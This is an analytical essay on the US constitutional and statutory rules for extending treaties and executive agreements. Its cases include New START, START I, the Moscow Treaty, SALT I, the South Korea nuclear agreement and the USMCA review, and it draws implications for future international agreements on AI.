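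A vote in the Russian parliament can decide whether a treaty takes effect. In 2000 the Duma made the entry into force of START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts, conditional on the United States ratifying certain agreements on missile defence, and START II never took effect (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, 2010). If the Duma had attached a similar condition to the 2021 extension, New START would probably have expired on 5 February, even though both presidents wanted to keep it.

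### Expiry and voluntary restraint

The extension kept the treaty in force but did not ensure that the parties carried it out. They had stopped inspections in early 2020 because of the pandemic. On 21 February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its implementation of the treaty (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*). The suspension did not extend the treaty's term, which ended on schedule in February 2026.

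In September 2025 President Putin proposed keeping part of the treaty, but Washington sent no formal reply. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, point out that the proposal covered the central numerical limits but not the definitions or the verification. Without these, each government can decide for itself which weapons count towards a limit, and neither can easily check the other's total.

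Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein discussed a report by the news site Axios of a more modest arrangement. President Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had apparently agreed with the Russians, on the sidelines of talks in Abu Dhabi, to stay within the limits for six months while the two sides began discussing a new treaty. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US officials denied that any informal agreement existed. If there was one, its six months ended in August, the same month Kommersant reported that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under the current conditions.

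Talks had still not begun by 28 September 2026, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" because negotiating a replacement would take a long time. The United States wants China to join any new treaty. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia answers that Britain and France should then join too.

DeCamp found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the treaty expired. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been under the treaty, which provided for inspections and data exchanges. Lewis expected that American submarines might return to sea with more warheads, and that Russia would have no way of knowing.

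### Would a second extension have needed the Senate?

International law allowed the two governments to keep New START in force after 5 February 2026. At any time before that date, they could have agreed on a protocol amending the treaty to change its end date. They would have needed this new instrument because Article XIV gave them no power to extend the treaty beyond five years. Lewis is right that, under Article XIV, New START had been extended "the one time it was allowed" and could not legally be extended again.

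In the United States, such a protocol would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although there is no official ruling on the question. The State Department's assurance in 2010 that extension needed no vote covered only an agreement under Article XIV, which allowed no more than five years. By 2026 the parties had used all five, and the Senate had not consented in advance to any further extension.

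The Senate's declarations support the same conclusion. A protocol that changed the end date would have modified the treaty's own terms, so the declaration on modifications would have applied more naturally to it than to the 2021 notes. Another declaration states that agreements obliging the United States to limit its forces "in any militarily significant manner" may be made only as treaties with the Senate's consent. From 6 February 2026, a protocol would have been the sole source of such an obligation, because without it the United States would have been free to exceed the treaty's limits. This weakens the argument, which a president could have made, that a protocol would only continue existing limits.

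The declarations express the Senate's intent but, unlike the conditions, do not bind the president. A determined president might have tried to use an executive agreement, with or without an ordinary act of Congress. Senators would then have had a strong argument that the president was bypassing them, and the Russian government would have had reason to doubt that the commitment would last.

Russia would have followed much the same domestic procedure for a second extension, because a protocol on arms control needs a federal law under Article 15, as the 2021 agreement did. The US president could extend the treaty alone for up to five years, but 34 senators could probably have blocked any extension past that limit.

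Voluntary pledges have drawn criticism because they avoid both legislatures. When the 1991 START treaty expired in December 2009, Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the treaty until its replacement was ready. Spring (2009), in *Don't Circumvent the Senate's Important Role in Negotiating Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties*, objected that the administration was holding the United States to a treaty that no longer existed and bypassing the Senate. This goes too far as a legal argument, because such a pledge is not binding. It is stronger as a political complaint, since a government that keeps its forces within expired limits for years largely achieves what an extension would, without asking the Senate to approve one.

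## When the US Senate has to vote again

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent to a treaty but has no rule on extending one. In practice, the executive generally treats an agreement to move a treaty's end date as a modification, because the date is one of the treaty's terms, and sends it to the Senate for advice and consent. The 2021 extension of New START was an exception because it relied on a clause that senators had approved in 2010.

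The default rule follows from an older rule about changing treaties. According to the State Department's digests of international law, only an instrument that has gone through the treaty process can normally modify a treaty. In the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles assured Senator William Jenner that the executive could modify a treaty only by "another instrument of equal formality", meaning another treaty with the Senate's consent. But the original treaty can set a different procedure, and most of the legal argument about extension concerns how much a treaty can authorise in this way.

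Going back to the Senate carries risks besides losing the final vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act on a treaty, which then stays before the committee from one Congress to the next. A new treaty can still be approved after years of delay, but an extension is of little use once the original treaty has expired. If the committee sends an extension to the full Senate, a simple majority can amend the text or attach reservations before the final two-thirds vote. Opponents could therefore demand other changes even if the protocol changes only a single date.

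### Extensions that needed the treaty process

The 1822 commercial convention between the United States and France allowed either side to end it on six months' notice. France later gave notice, but asked the United States to let the convention continue tacitly, three months at a time, until a new treaty replaced it. The State Department refused, calling the request "a proposal to modify the terms of the treaty", and said the government could not carry it out in the way France suggested.

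The department instead offered a new treaty that would change the convention to allow termination on three months' notice, and France accepted. Once the new treaty was in force, the two governments exchanged notes agreeing that it amounted to a withdrawal of the French notice of termination. France got roughly the short, rolling commitment it had wanted, but only after a new treaty had authorized it. The department similarly refused when Norway, Spain and Greece asked to postpone the end of their own treaties.

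An exchange of notes can record a change that needs the Senate's consent as well as one that does not, although the French case can be misread as a rule against such exchanges. Whether the Senate has to vote depends on where the president gets the authority to send the note. In 1941 the United States and Canada used notes to depart from a 1909 treaty so that more water could be diverted from the Niagara River to generate power. The notes provided that the arrangement would take effect "when approved by the Senate". The Senate approved it on 2 June and the president on 13 June.

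The State Department has made exceptions for some deadlines within a treaty. The United States has extended the time for setting up a commission by an exchange of notes, and in another case the commission's own members agreed to the extension. But the State Department told Italy that commissioners serving five-year terms under a treaty could not serve indefinitely without a new treaty. The most likely explanation is that a late start affects how the parties carry out a treaty, while an indefinite term changes what they agreed to. Extending a treaty's own end date clearly also changes what they agreed to.

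Even a short extension can go to the Senate. The 1976 Treaty of Friendship and Cooperation with Spain let American forces use military facilities there. In 1981 the two governments wanted eight more months while they negotiated a successor and Spain prepared to join NATO. The Senate gave its advice and consent to the extension. This is good evidence that the default rule has no exception for brief or temporary extensions. It does not prove that the Constitution required a vote, because a president may ask for consent when it is politically safer or when the Senate expects to be asked.

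### How the wheat agreements changed the procedure

The United States routinely submits extensions of commodity agreements to the Senate, including those for wheat, coffee, tin and sugar. Members of the International Wheat Agreement of 1971, for example, extended it more than half a dozen times before a successor replaced it in 1988.

The 1986 successor let the participating countries extend it for two years at a time by mutual consent, without formal ratification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recorded this arrangement in its 1987 report.

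The wording of the agreement is the most plausible reason for the simpler procedure, since neither the subject nor the Constitution had changed. The members no longer needed a new ratification for each extension. Extension by mutual consent also required US agreement each time, unlike the majority decision that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

The wheat case shows that negotiators can write an extension clause that needs no second ratification, and that a Senate committee can accept one. The Senate might not accept the same clause in a treaty on a more contentious subject. Wheat agreements attract less opposition than limits on weapons, so senators had less reason to defend their right to vote. Even if a treaty doesn't require its parties to ratify an extension, the US Constitution may still require the president to get the Senate's consent.

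### The case for advance consent

The argument that a clause like this removes the need for another Senate vote has four premises:

1. The Senate can consent to an act before the president performs it.
2. By consenting to a treaty, the Senate consents to every article, including the extension clause, and knows what the clause allows.
3. The extension stays within the limits of the clause.
4. The treaty's obligations stay the same, so the extension does not amend it.

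If all four are true, the president is using authority that the Senate has already given. A senior State Department official made this argument informally in a March 2020 briefing on New START, saying that the extension provision was "already baked into the text" that had received the Senate's advice and consent (quoted in *Russia in Global Affairs*).

Legally, the extension is an executive agreement based on an existing treaty. The *Restatement (Third)*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, states that a president may make an international agreement that a US treaty authorises.

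Agreements of this kind often deal with small matters. For example, the US-Japan convention on migratory birds lets the two governments change the list of protected birds by diplomatic note. Requiring a two-thirds Senate vote to add a species would seem disproportionate. It is less clear whether the same reasoning can justify extending limits on nuclear weapons for several years without a new Senate vote.

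### Can the Senate consent before the decision?

Advance consent reverses the usual order, in which the Senate votes after the president has signed a treaty. Galbraith (2012), in *Prospective Advice and Consent*, argues that the Constitution's text, its historical context and later practice leave the president and the Senate free to decide when consent comes and how specific it should be. On this reading, the Senate could approve a treaty in broad terms before negotiations begin. Galbraith thinks this would speed up treaty-making and strengthen American negotiators.

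This view has early support. When the Senate confirmed the negotiators of what became the Treaty of San Lorenzo with Spain, in the 1790s, it also promised to consent to the treaty they would negotiate, although no text existed yet.

If the Senate can do that, it should also be able to approve a future extension of a treaty whose text it has read. But Galbraith defends consent that the Senate gives deliberately, for a stated purpose, and advance consent to an extension usually has to be inferred from a vote on the whole treaty. A president who relies on Galbraith's argument therefore still needs evidence that the Senate agreed in advance to extend the particular treaty.

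*Presidential Power to Rejoin Treaties After Withdrawal*, a summary of Galbraith's later research, applies a similar idea to treaties that a president has left. Galbraith argues that a later president can rejoin them without new Senate consent. If so, the original consent remains valid after a president first acts on it. This only partly supports the case for extension, because rejoining a treaty does not change the end date that senators approved.

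Modern treaties provide more direct evidence. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties adjust their limits on ozone-depleting substances, as a last resort by a two-thirds majority vote that binds all of them. By consenting to the protocol, the Senate presumably accepted these later adjustments too. Adjustments can make obligations stricter, which goes further than extending existing ones.

In a 1980 report on a convention against dumping waste at sea, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said it would approve automatic amendment procedures only case by case, and "only with respect to technical provisions". It also expected the administration to tell it about amendments early enough for it to object before they took effect. It is hard to call a treaty's duration a technical provision, but this was one committee's statement about amendments, and the full Senate has since approved arms control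 treaties with extension clauses.

### Koplow's warning

In *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment?*, Koplow (1992) expected the next intense constitutional conflict between the executive and Congress to be over procedures that let governments modify arms control agreements without the Senate. Koplow thought the dispute might become "bitter, protracted, and ultimately destructive" to the coordinated conduct of national security policy unless the two branches could find solutions acceptable to both.

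The procedures that worried Koplow mostly concern how parties carry out and verify a treaty. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles set up a commission that could change the treaty's verification procedures. An extension leaves those details alone but keeps the whole treaty in force, so it may matter more to senators than any technical change. Koplow's warning therefore applies at least as strongly to extension, though extension was not its main subject.

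Such a conflict arose over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Clinton administration argued that the president could decide which new states had taken its place in the treaty. Many senators thought this could turn a two-party treaty into one with several parties, which would be an amendment. In 1997 the Senate consented to an unrelated agreement on the condition that the president promise to submit any such change to it. Clinton objected that the decision belonged to the president, but he made the promise.

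The administration had also negotiated an agreement on which missile defences the treaty allowed. It accepted that this was a substantive change but argued that an ordinary act of Congress could approve it. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) took the same position. The administration agreed to submit the agreement to the Senate because it needed senators to take up a separate convention on chemical weapons. Political bargaining decided both disputes, and neither produced a ruling that would help a president who wanted to extend a treaty alone.

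### What the Senate was told about START I

Presidents can reduce the risk of a dispute by telling senators what an extension clause means before they vote. The executive branch did this for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in an article-by-article analysis, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Article XVII of the treaty allowed the parties to extend its 15-year term five years at a time.

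According to the analysis, a five-year extension would not amend the treaty or need ratification, but an extension of any other length would need both an amendment and ratification. The executive was therefore claiming the power to extend the treaty without ratification, while conceding that this power covered only a five-year extension.

The same analysis treats several other decisions the same way. For instance, the parties could agree to allow more space launch facilities, or to exclude a particular type of aircraft from the treaty's definition of a heavy bomber. These decisions would not amend the treaty, because it already authorised them. Other changes to the main text, apart from technical corrections, would need an amendment. Extension was one of a limited set of options that the Senate could examine in advance.

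The five-year rule could, oddly, require a Senate vote for a short extension but not for a longer one. START I expired four months before the United States and Russia signed New START. Under the 1991 analysis, a one-year extension to cover the gap would have required a Senate vote, but a five-year extension would not have. The parties could have chosen five years and still replaced the treaty early, because Article XVII ended an extension when a later arms reduction agreement took over.

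The United States and Russia had other reasons not to use START I's extension clause. It would have extended the treaty unchanged, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither government wanted that, because some provisions had begun to interfere with their military programmes. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had also become parties after the Soviet Union broke up, so all five states would have had to agree.

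### The open-ended clause in the Moscow Treaty

The Moscow Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in May 2002, required each country to reduce its strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. The treaty would expire on that day unless the parties agreed to extend it. Article IV did not limit the length or number of extensions.

President George W. Bush sent the Moscow Treaty to the Senate on 20 June 2002. In a covering letter, printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that the parties could extend the treaty but did not say whether the Senate would vote on an extension. In the accompanying analysis, the administration argued that an extension would not need the Senate's consent because the treaty authorised it, which would make it an agreement pursuant to the treaty. The Arms Control Association's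 *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002) reproduces the full text.

At the first hearing, Joe Biden, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that Powell's testimony and the president's letters and analysis would become part of the authoritative record of the treaty's meaning and legal effect (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction*, 2002). The Senate had insisted on this for a decade. A president who later relied on Article IV could therefore point to clear written notice given before the vote.

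The analysis shows what the executive believed and what senators knew. That notice does not settle the constitutional question, because it cannot give the president a power that the Constitution withholds. A senator, almost certainly Biden, still called the question open in the later floor debate.

The Senate nevertheless approved the treaty by 95 votes to none on 6 March 2003. According to the Acronym Institute, senators voted down two proposed additions to the resolution, one requiring Senate approval for withdrawal and the other requiring annual compliance reports. Neither was about extension. The Congressional Research Service notes that New START superseded the treaty, so the governments never tested Article IV.

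### Does an extension need a limit?

The extension clauses in START I and the Moscow Treaty gave a president different amounts of power. Each START I extension had to last exactly five years, though the parties could agree on several in succession. Under the Moscow Treaty, the two governments could have agreed on a single 50-year extension. New START's five-year maximum was stricter than either.

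The executive can defend even an open-ended extension clause. The Senate often consents to treaties with no end date, so it should be able to approve one that may last just as long if governments keep agreeing to extend it. Such a clause arguably commits the United States to less than a treaty with no end date does, since the treaty lapses unless both governments decide to continue. The Moscow Treaty also allowed either side to leave on three months' notice.

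But a senator may vote for a treaty because it will end. The negotiators of START I chose 15 years because they thought ten too short and 20 too long, given how far politics and technology might change. One extension would have taken the treaty to 20 years, and the governments would have had a chance to reconsider at year 15, but the Senate would not. If a treaty limits how long it can be extended, senators can at least calculate the longest commitment they are approving. Without a limit, their consent covers circumstances that nobody can predict, and it is harder to argue that they really considered the extension.

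The better view is that an open-ended clause is valid if the Senate approves it knowingly, but that the case for relying on it weakens as the extension gets longer. Existing practice does not establish how long an extension can be before a president would have to return to the Senate.

### Do the obligations stay the same?

An extension can change the effect of a treaty's obligations without changing their wording. The Moscow Treaty's warhead limit, for example, applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. In written answers to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Powell explained that the same limit would continue to apply if the parties extended the treaty. An extension would therefore have turned a one-day limit into a continuing one.

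Powell's answer helps the case for advance consent because senators received it before they voted, so they knew that the word "limit" would matter mainly if the treaty continued. Without that explanation, opponents could have argued that the extension imposed a new obligation rather than continuing an existing one.

The Senate has insisted on a further vote when it thought a treaty clause could significantly change American obligations. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 allowed its members to invite other states to join. The Foreign Relations Committee said that new members "might radically alter our obligations", since the United States would have to help defend them. It recommended the treaty after the president promised to seek the Senate's consent to each admission. In the committee's view, approving the treaty did not automatically let the president use this clause alone.

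Extending a treaty differs from adding allies because it does not add a new state to defend or a new weapon to give up. But opponents could reasonably reply that the same limit becomes more burdensome as conditions change. In the debate over New START's limits in 2025 and 2026, some American experts objected that keeping them for another year would slow the response to China's growing arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026).

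This objection is stronger as policy than as law. Circumstances always change before a treaty is extended, so if that alone made an extension an amendment, the parties could never use an extension clause. The legal position changes if the parties rewrite a limit, add a member or keep only some of the articles. In 2002 Powell suggested that the United States and Russia might later extend START I's verification provisions between themselves, without the other parties. That would have been a new agreement made from parts of the old treaty, and START I's extension clause would not have covered it.

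### A test for a proposed extension

These questions give a reasonable answer in most cases, assuming the Senate approved the original treaty:

1. **Will the extension bind the United States in law?** If the governments only promise to keep observing the limits, the promise may not need Senate action.
2. **Does the treaty authorise an extension?** If it does not, the default rule applies and the president should expect to need a Senate vote, even for a few months.
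3. **Does the proposal fit the clause?** The president should check its length, the number of earlier extensions, any deadline and which parties must agree. An extension outside those limits is an amendment and normally needs a vote.
4. **Do the obligations stay the same?** If the parties change them, the Senate normally has to approve the change.
5. **What did senators know and require?** A written statement that no vote would be needed supports the president, while a condition requiring a vote defeats the argument for advance consent.

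A president has the strongest case for acting alone when a clear clause limits the length of the extension, the executive has explained that clause to the Senate, and the extension changes nothing else. START I's five-year option met this standard. However, presidents have sought Senate approval even for short extensions, as with the Spanish extension.

Practice is unsettled where the clause has no limit, where the executive never told senators what it thought the clause allowed, or where an extension would greatly increase an obligation's practical effect. In those cases the Senate could claim that its original consent did not cover the extension.

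No court has ruled whether a president may extend a treaty under such a clause without a new Senate vote. The Supreme Court's decision in *Charlton v. Kelly* (1913) suggests that judges might defer to the executive. An American facing extradition to Italy argued that Italy had broken the extradition treaty by refusing to hand over its own citizens. The Court upheld the extradition because the executive had chosen to treat the treaty as still in force. But that treaty had not reached an end date, so the Court did not have to decide whether the executive could extend it.

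## Extending US agreements that did not go through the Senate

Most binding agreements between the United States and other countries are executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate as treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). The authority to extend an executive agreement, like the authority to make one, has to come from the Constitution, an earlier treaty or Congress.

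### Who can extend which agreement

A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces and conducting diplomacy. The president can extend it alone, because the president could lawfully make the same agreement again if it lapsed.

However, extending an agreement does not give the president any power that was lacking when it was signed. In 1953 a federal appeals court struck down an executive agreement meant to keep out imported potatoes, partly because the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress. The president could probably promise to share government research on AI safety without Congress, but probably could not agree to binding limits on what companies may train, since enforcing them would require a statute.

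Congress can authorise agreements before the president makes them. In 1792, for example, it let the Postmaster General arrange to exchange mail with foreign post offices. The president can extend such an agreement if the authorising statute is still in force and covers the extension.

Congress can also approve a text after the president has negotiated it, as it did for all 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States joined between 1985 and 2020. Congress then approves any extension clause along with the rest of the text. The argument that it consented to the extension in advance is the same as for a treaty, except that the consent comes from majorities in both houses instead of two-thirds of the senators present. Without an extension clause, the president normally has to ask Congress for a new act.

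Some recent trade agreements have a less certain legal basis. The executive branch concluded a 2023 agreement with Japan on minerals for car batteries without submitting it to Congress, and several members disputed the executive's authority to do so. Extending such an agreement would reopen that dispute.

Congress can also require its approval for later decisions. In 2023 it approved a trade agreement with Taiwan that the executive had not submitted for approval. The approving act bars any further agreement under the same trade initiative from taking effect unless Congress expressly approves it. President Biden objected to other parts of the act, such as the duty to show negotiating texts to congressional committees, but not to this requirement. If a similar statute applied to an AI agreement, an exchange of notes moving the end date might count as a further agreement and need a vote in Congress.

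### Can a statute replace a treaty?

Since the 1940s, American lawyers have argued over whether an act of Congress can approve any agreement that the Senate could approve as a treaty. They call this the interchangeability debate. It matters for extension because a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so 34 senators can block it, while a statute does not need that majority.

Hathaway (2008) argues in *Treaties' End* that nearly all agreements now made as treaties should go to both houses of Congress instead. This would give the House of Representatives a vote and stop a small minority of senators from holding up an agreement for years. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, reached the Senate in 1994 and was still pending when Hathaway wrote. A statute approving an agreement can also contain the domestic law needed to carry it out, and can restrict the president's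 power to withdraw.

Hathaway makes this case only for agreements that Congress approves after negotiation, and does not regard authorisation in advance as an adequate substitute for a treaty vote. An extension clause falls between the two, but is much closer to approving a finished text than to giving the president a general licence to negotiate. Congress has read the obligations that may be extended, though it cannot know the circumstances in which a president will extend them.

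Opponents point out that the Constitution sets out only one procedure for making treaties. Edwin Borchard found nothing in it in 1945 to justify Congress approving international agreements at all, according to *Using Framework Statutes to Facilitate U.S. Treaty Making* (2004). Laurence Tribe argued in 1995 that the treaty procedure is exclusive.

Louis Henkin considered statutes and treaties generally interchangeable, but expected doubts if Congress used a statute for a major alliance or a disarmament arrangement. This more limited objection is the most relevant to AI, because limits on military AI would raise those doubts, whereas common rules for testing commercial products probably would not.

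An agreement's duration may matter too. Christopher Stone suggested in 2002 that the Constitution lets the president choose the statutory route for a temporary national security accord. On that view, repeated extensions could weaken an agreement's legal basis, because a five-year AI agreement that Congress had approved as a stopgap would look less temporary after its third renewal.

Courts have avoided the dispute. When opponents argued that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was void because the Senate had not approved it as a treaty, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question. NAFTA had won 61.6% of the Senate vote in 1993, short of the two-thirds a treaty requires.

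### Changing an existing treaty by statute

In its 1996 opinion, the Justice Department also considered whether a statute could authorise changes to a treaty that the Senate had already approved. Its lawyers distinguished between a treaty's two legal effects. A treaty can operate as law within the United States, and a later act of Congress can override that law. It is also a binding promise between countries, which Congress cannot cancel but the parties can agree to change. The remaining question was who could agree to a change on behalf of the United States.

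The lawyers concluded that a president acting with Congress's authorisation can draw on the powers of both branches, and that these powers are enough without a two-thirds Senate vote. They pointed out that Congress has its own powers over war and defence. In 1921, after the Senate had refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, Congress authorised the president by joint resolution to end the war with Germany. A joint resolution passes both houses and normally goes to the president for signature.

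They also cited the Senate's own practice. When it approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Senate insisted that the president keep to the interpretation that the president and the Senate shared at the time. It allowed that interpretation to change through a new treaty or protocol with its consent, or through "the enactment of a statute".

This reasoning also covers extension, because changing an end date modifies a treaty. If the department is right, Congress could have authorised a second extension of New START by statute before February 2026, even if 34 senators had opposed it.

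The opinion would give a president useful legal support, but it does not bind the Senate or the courts. There are also few precedents in arms control. The opinion quotes a State Department lawyer who wrote in 1988 that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. The exception was presumably the 1972 Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union.

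### Section 33 and limits on AI

Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now codified as 22 U.S.C. 2573, requires a president to get either Senate approval of a treaty or further legislation from Congress before committing the United States to cut or cap its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The section has had this scope since an amendment in 1994.

Section 33 therefore allows a statute instead of a treaty, although the Senate insisted on a treaty for the same kind of limit in its 2010 declaration on New START. The section's prohibition covers action taken under that act or any other. A president could argue that an agreement based only on constitutional powers is not covered, but this would defeat much of the section's purpose and risk a conflict with Congress.

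Whether limits on AI fall under section 33 depends on whom and what they restrict. A binding ban on certain autonomous weapons would clearly limit armaments, and it would need a treaty or a statute if it were militarily significant. Section 33 would not require either for a duty on companies to report accidents.

A cap on the computing power used to train any AI model is harder to classify. If the cap covered the Defense Department, it could prevent the armed forces from building systems for targeting or cyberattack, and section 33 would probably apply. If it covered only private companies, the armed forces might still lose access to better models, but the United States would not have promised to limit its own forces or armaments. The president could then reasonably argue that section 33 did not apply, though other law might still require a statute. Drafters should assume that section 33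 applies to any agreement that materially restricts military systems.

The same test applies to an extension. If Congress approves military limits for five years and the agreement has no extension clause, binding the United States for a sixth year creates an obligation that Congress has not authorised. If Congress approves an agreement that lets the president extend those limits once, for five years, that approval can reasonably count as the legislation section 33 requires.

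### SALT I: a fixed term and no extension clause

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and went to the Senate. The Interim Agreement, which limited launchers for long-range missiles, was to last five years. The State Department recommended sending it to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution, because it was limited in scope and time and was meant to lead to a fuller treaty. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as essentially a holding action.

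In *Public Law 92-448* (1972), Congress approved the agreement and authorised the president to accept it. The Senate had first amended the resolution, and the best-known amendment, from Senator Henry Jackson, urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower force levels than the Soviet Union. The House accepted the Senate's changes by 308 votes to 4 on 25 September, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*. Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, and the agreement entered into force on 3 October.

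By the summer of 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union had not finished negotiating SALT II. The Interim Agreement had no extension clause, and President Carter's advisers discussed what to do about its expiry in October. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance did not want a debate in Congress at that point. Defense Secretary Harold Brown noted that Congress would probably be away for all of August. Another official, David Aaron, pointed out that the Soviet Union might reject an extension. The committee decided to take no action for the time being.

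In late September the two governments issued separate statements instead. Each said it intended to take no action inconsistent with the Interim Agreement while negotiations continued, provided the other showed similar restraint. The agreement expired on 3 October 1977.

The statements kept the limits as policy but created no legal obligation, so the administration could argue that section 33 did not require Congress to approve them. If the agreement approved in 1972 had included an extension clause, the limits might have stayed legally binding without the debate that Vance wanted to avoid.

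### South Korea: two more years by act of Congress

The civilian nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and South Korea signed in 1972 was due to expire on 19 March 2014. Negotiations on a successor stalled because South Korea wanted advance permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, both of which can produce material for weapons. The two governments decided to seek a two-year extension so that they could keep negotiating.

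Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the president must submit a new agreement of this kind to Congress. If the agreement meets all the act's non-proliferation conditions, it can take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a law to stop it. Otherwise, Congress must approve it. The 1972 agreement predated the stricter conditions that Congress added in 1978, so the governments could not extend it unchanged just by exchanging notes.

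Congress passed a special act, Public Law 113-81, which President Obama signed on 12 February 2014, five weeks before the deadline. The act authorised him to extend the agreement to no later than 19 March 2016. The House had approved an earlier version by 407 votes to none. The successor agreement entered into force in November 2015, about four months before the extension ran out.

The act gave the negotiators time but did not give the president a continuing power to extend the agreement, so the administration would have needed another act if the talks had failed again. This approach worked because hardly anyone in Congress objected. An extension of a disputed AI agreement might not get floor time in both houses before the deadline, even if a majority supported it.

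### The North American trade agreement: renewal by three leaders

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020, is the first US free trade agreement with this kind of review and extension clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). American negotiators originally proposed a five-year limit, after which the president would decide whether to continue. Canada and Mexico objected that this would create uncertainty for investors, and the three governments settled on a 16-year term with an early review.

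The International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023) contains the clause, Article 34.7. At a joint review on the agreement's sixth anniversary, each country confirms in writing, "through its head of government", whether it wants to extend the agreement for another 16 years. If all three do, the extension is automatic. If any of them declines, the countries review the agreement every year, and the three leaders can still extend it at any time before it expires.

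The extension can take effect without any country completing domestic procedures, whereas an amendment normally takes effect only after each country has notified the others that it has approved the change under its own law.

The clause does not specify when the second 16 years would begin. If they follow the first term, the agreement would run until 2052, but if they start when the leaders confirm the new term, a confirmation in July 2026 would have extended the agreement only to 2042. An AI agreement should give the new expiry date or state how to calculate it.

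#### The July 2026 review

Canada and Mexico supported renewal at the first review on 1 July 2026. The United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026).

The refusal did not end the agreement. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that all rights and obligations under the agreement continue until 1 July 2036 unless the three leaders extend it. Mendoza's *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (2026) likewise described the agreement in November as in force but not renewed.

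Holding the first review ten years before expiry let the United States demand changes without immediately ending the agreement. Before the meeting, Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, called ten more years of the agreement the "worst-case scenario", according to Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026). However, the agreement could end sooner for any of the three countries, because each can withdraw on six months' notice.

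The leaders can extend the agreement in writing, but they may not be able to change its terms that way. If the United States agrees to renew it only in return for new terms, those terms may need an amendment, and Congress would have to vote on any that require changes to US law. A government that opposes a simple extension can therefore bring legislatures back into the process by asking for changes.

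#### Who decides for the United States?

The statute that approved the agreement requires the president to consult Congress before each review, following the procedure in the U.S. Code's *Participation in joint reviews with Canada and Mexico*. The Trade Representative must publish a notice at least 270 days before a review and hold a public hearing. At least 180 days before a six-year review, the Trade Representative must also report the proposed American position to congressional committees. The statute does not require Congress to approve that position.

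In December 2025, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer reported orally in closed briefings, and some members of Congress complained because they wanted a written document. A statute that specifies the form of a report would avoid this dispute.

The Congressional Research Service considers it plausible that Congress left the final decision to the president, because Congress wrote detailed rules on consultation and would probably have included an approval vote if it had wanted one. But the Senate Finance Committee said in its report on the bill that the phrase "through its head of government" concerns only how a country communicates its decision, and that domestic law determines who makes it.

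*Could Congress Extend the USMCA for Another Term?* (2026) asks whether Congress could use this reading to extend the agreement by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. This would probably fail if the president refused to cooperate, because Canada and Mexico could not easily treat a resolution as confirmation through the American head of government. Congress would have a stronger case if it passed a statute requiring its approval before the president could confirm an extension.

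The president could draw some support from a 2018 Justice Department memorandum on leaving NAFTA. It argued that when Congress approves an agreement containing a withdrawal procedure and does not restrict that procedure, the president may use it without further approval from Congress. The same reasoning could apply to an extension procedure, which is also part of the approved text. However, the Justice Department had pointed out in 1996 that a power to end obligations does not imply a power to add to them. The president therefore needs to show that Congress approved the extension clause.

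The implementing legislation has no separate end date. It ceases to have effect when the agreement is no longer in force for the United States. If the leaders extended the agreement, the legislation would remain in effect, and Congress would not have to renew it either.

### Choosing between a statute and a treaty

In practice, a statute often needs nearly as many Senate votes as a treaty. A statute requires a simple majority in each house and normally the president's signature, but senators can usually delay a bill until 60 of them vote to end debate. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, but it does not need House approval, so it may be easier to approve than a statute when the opposing party controls the House.

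Congress can make it easier to pass an act extending an agreement. Under trade promotion authority, a procedure that expired in 2021, both houses had to vote on a qualifying trade agreement without amendments, and senators could not block it by prolonging debate. A similar procedure for an AI agreement would help most if an extension needed a new act shortly before the agreement expired.

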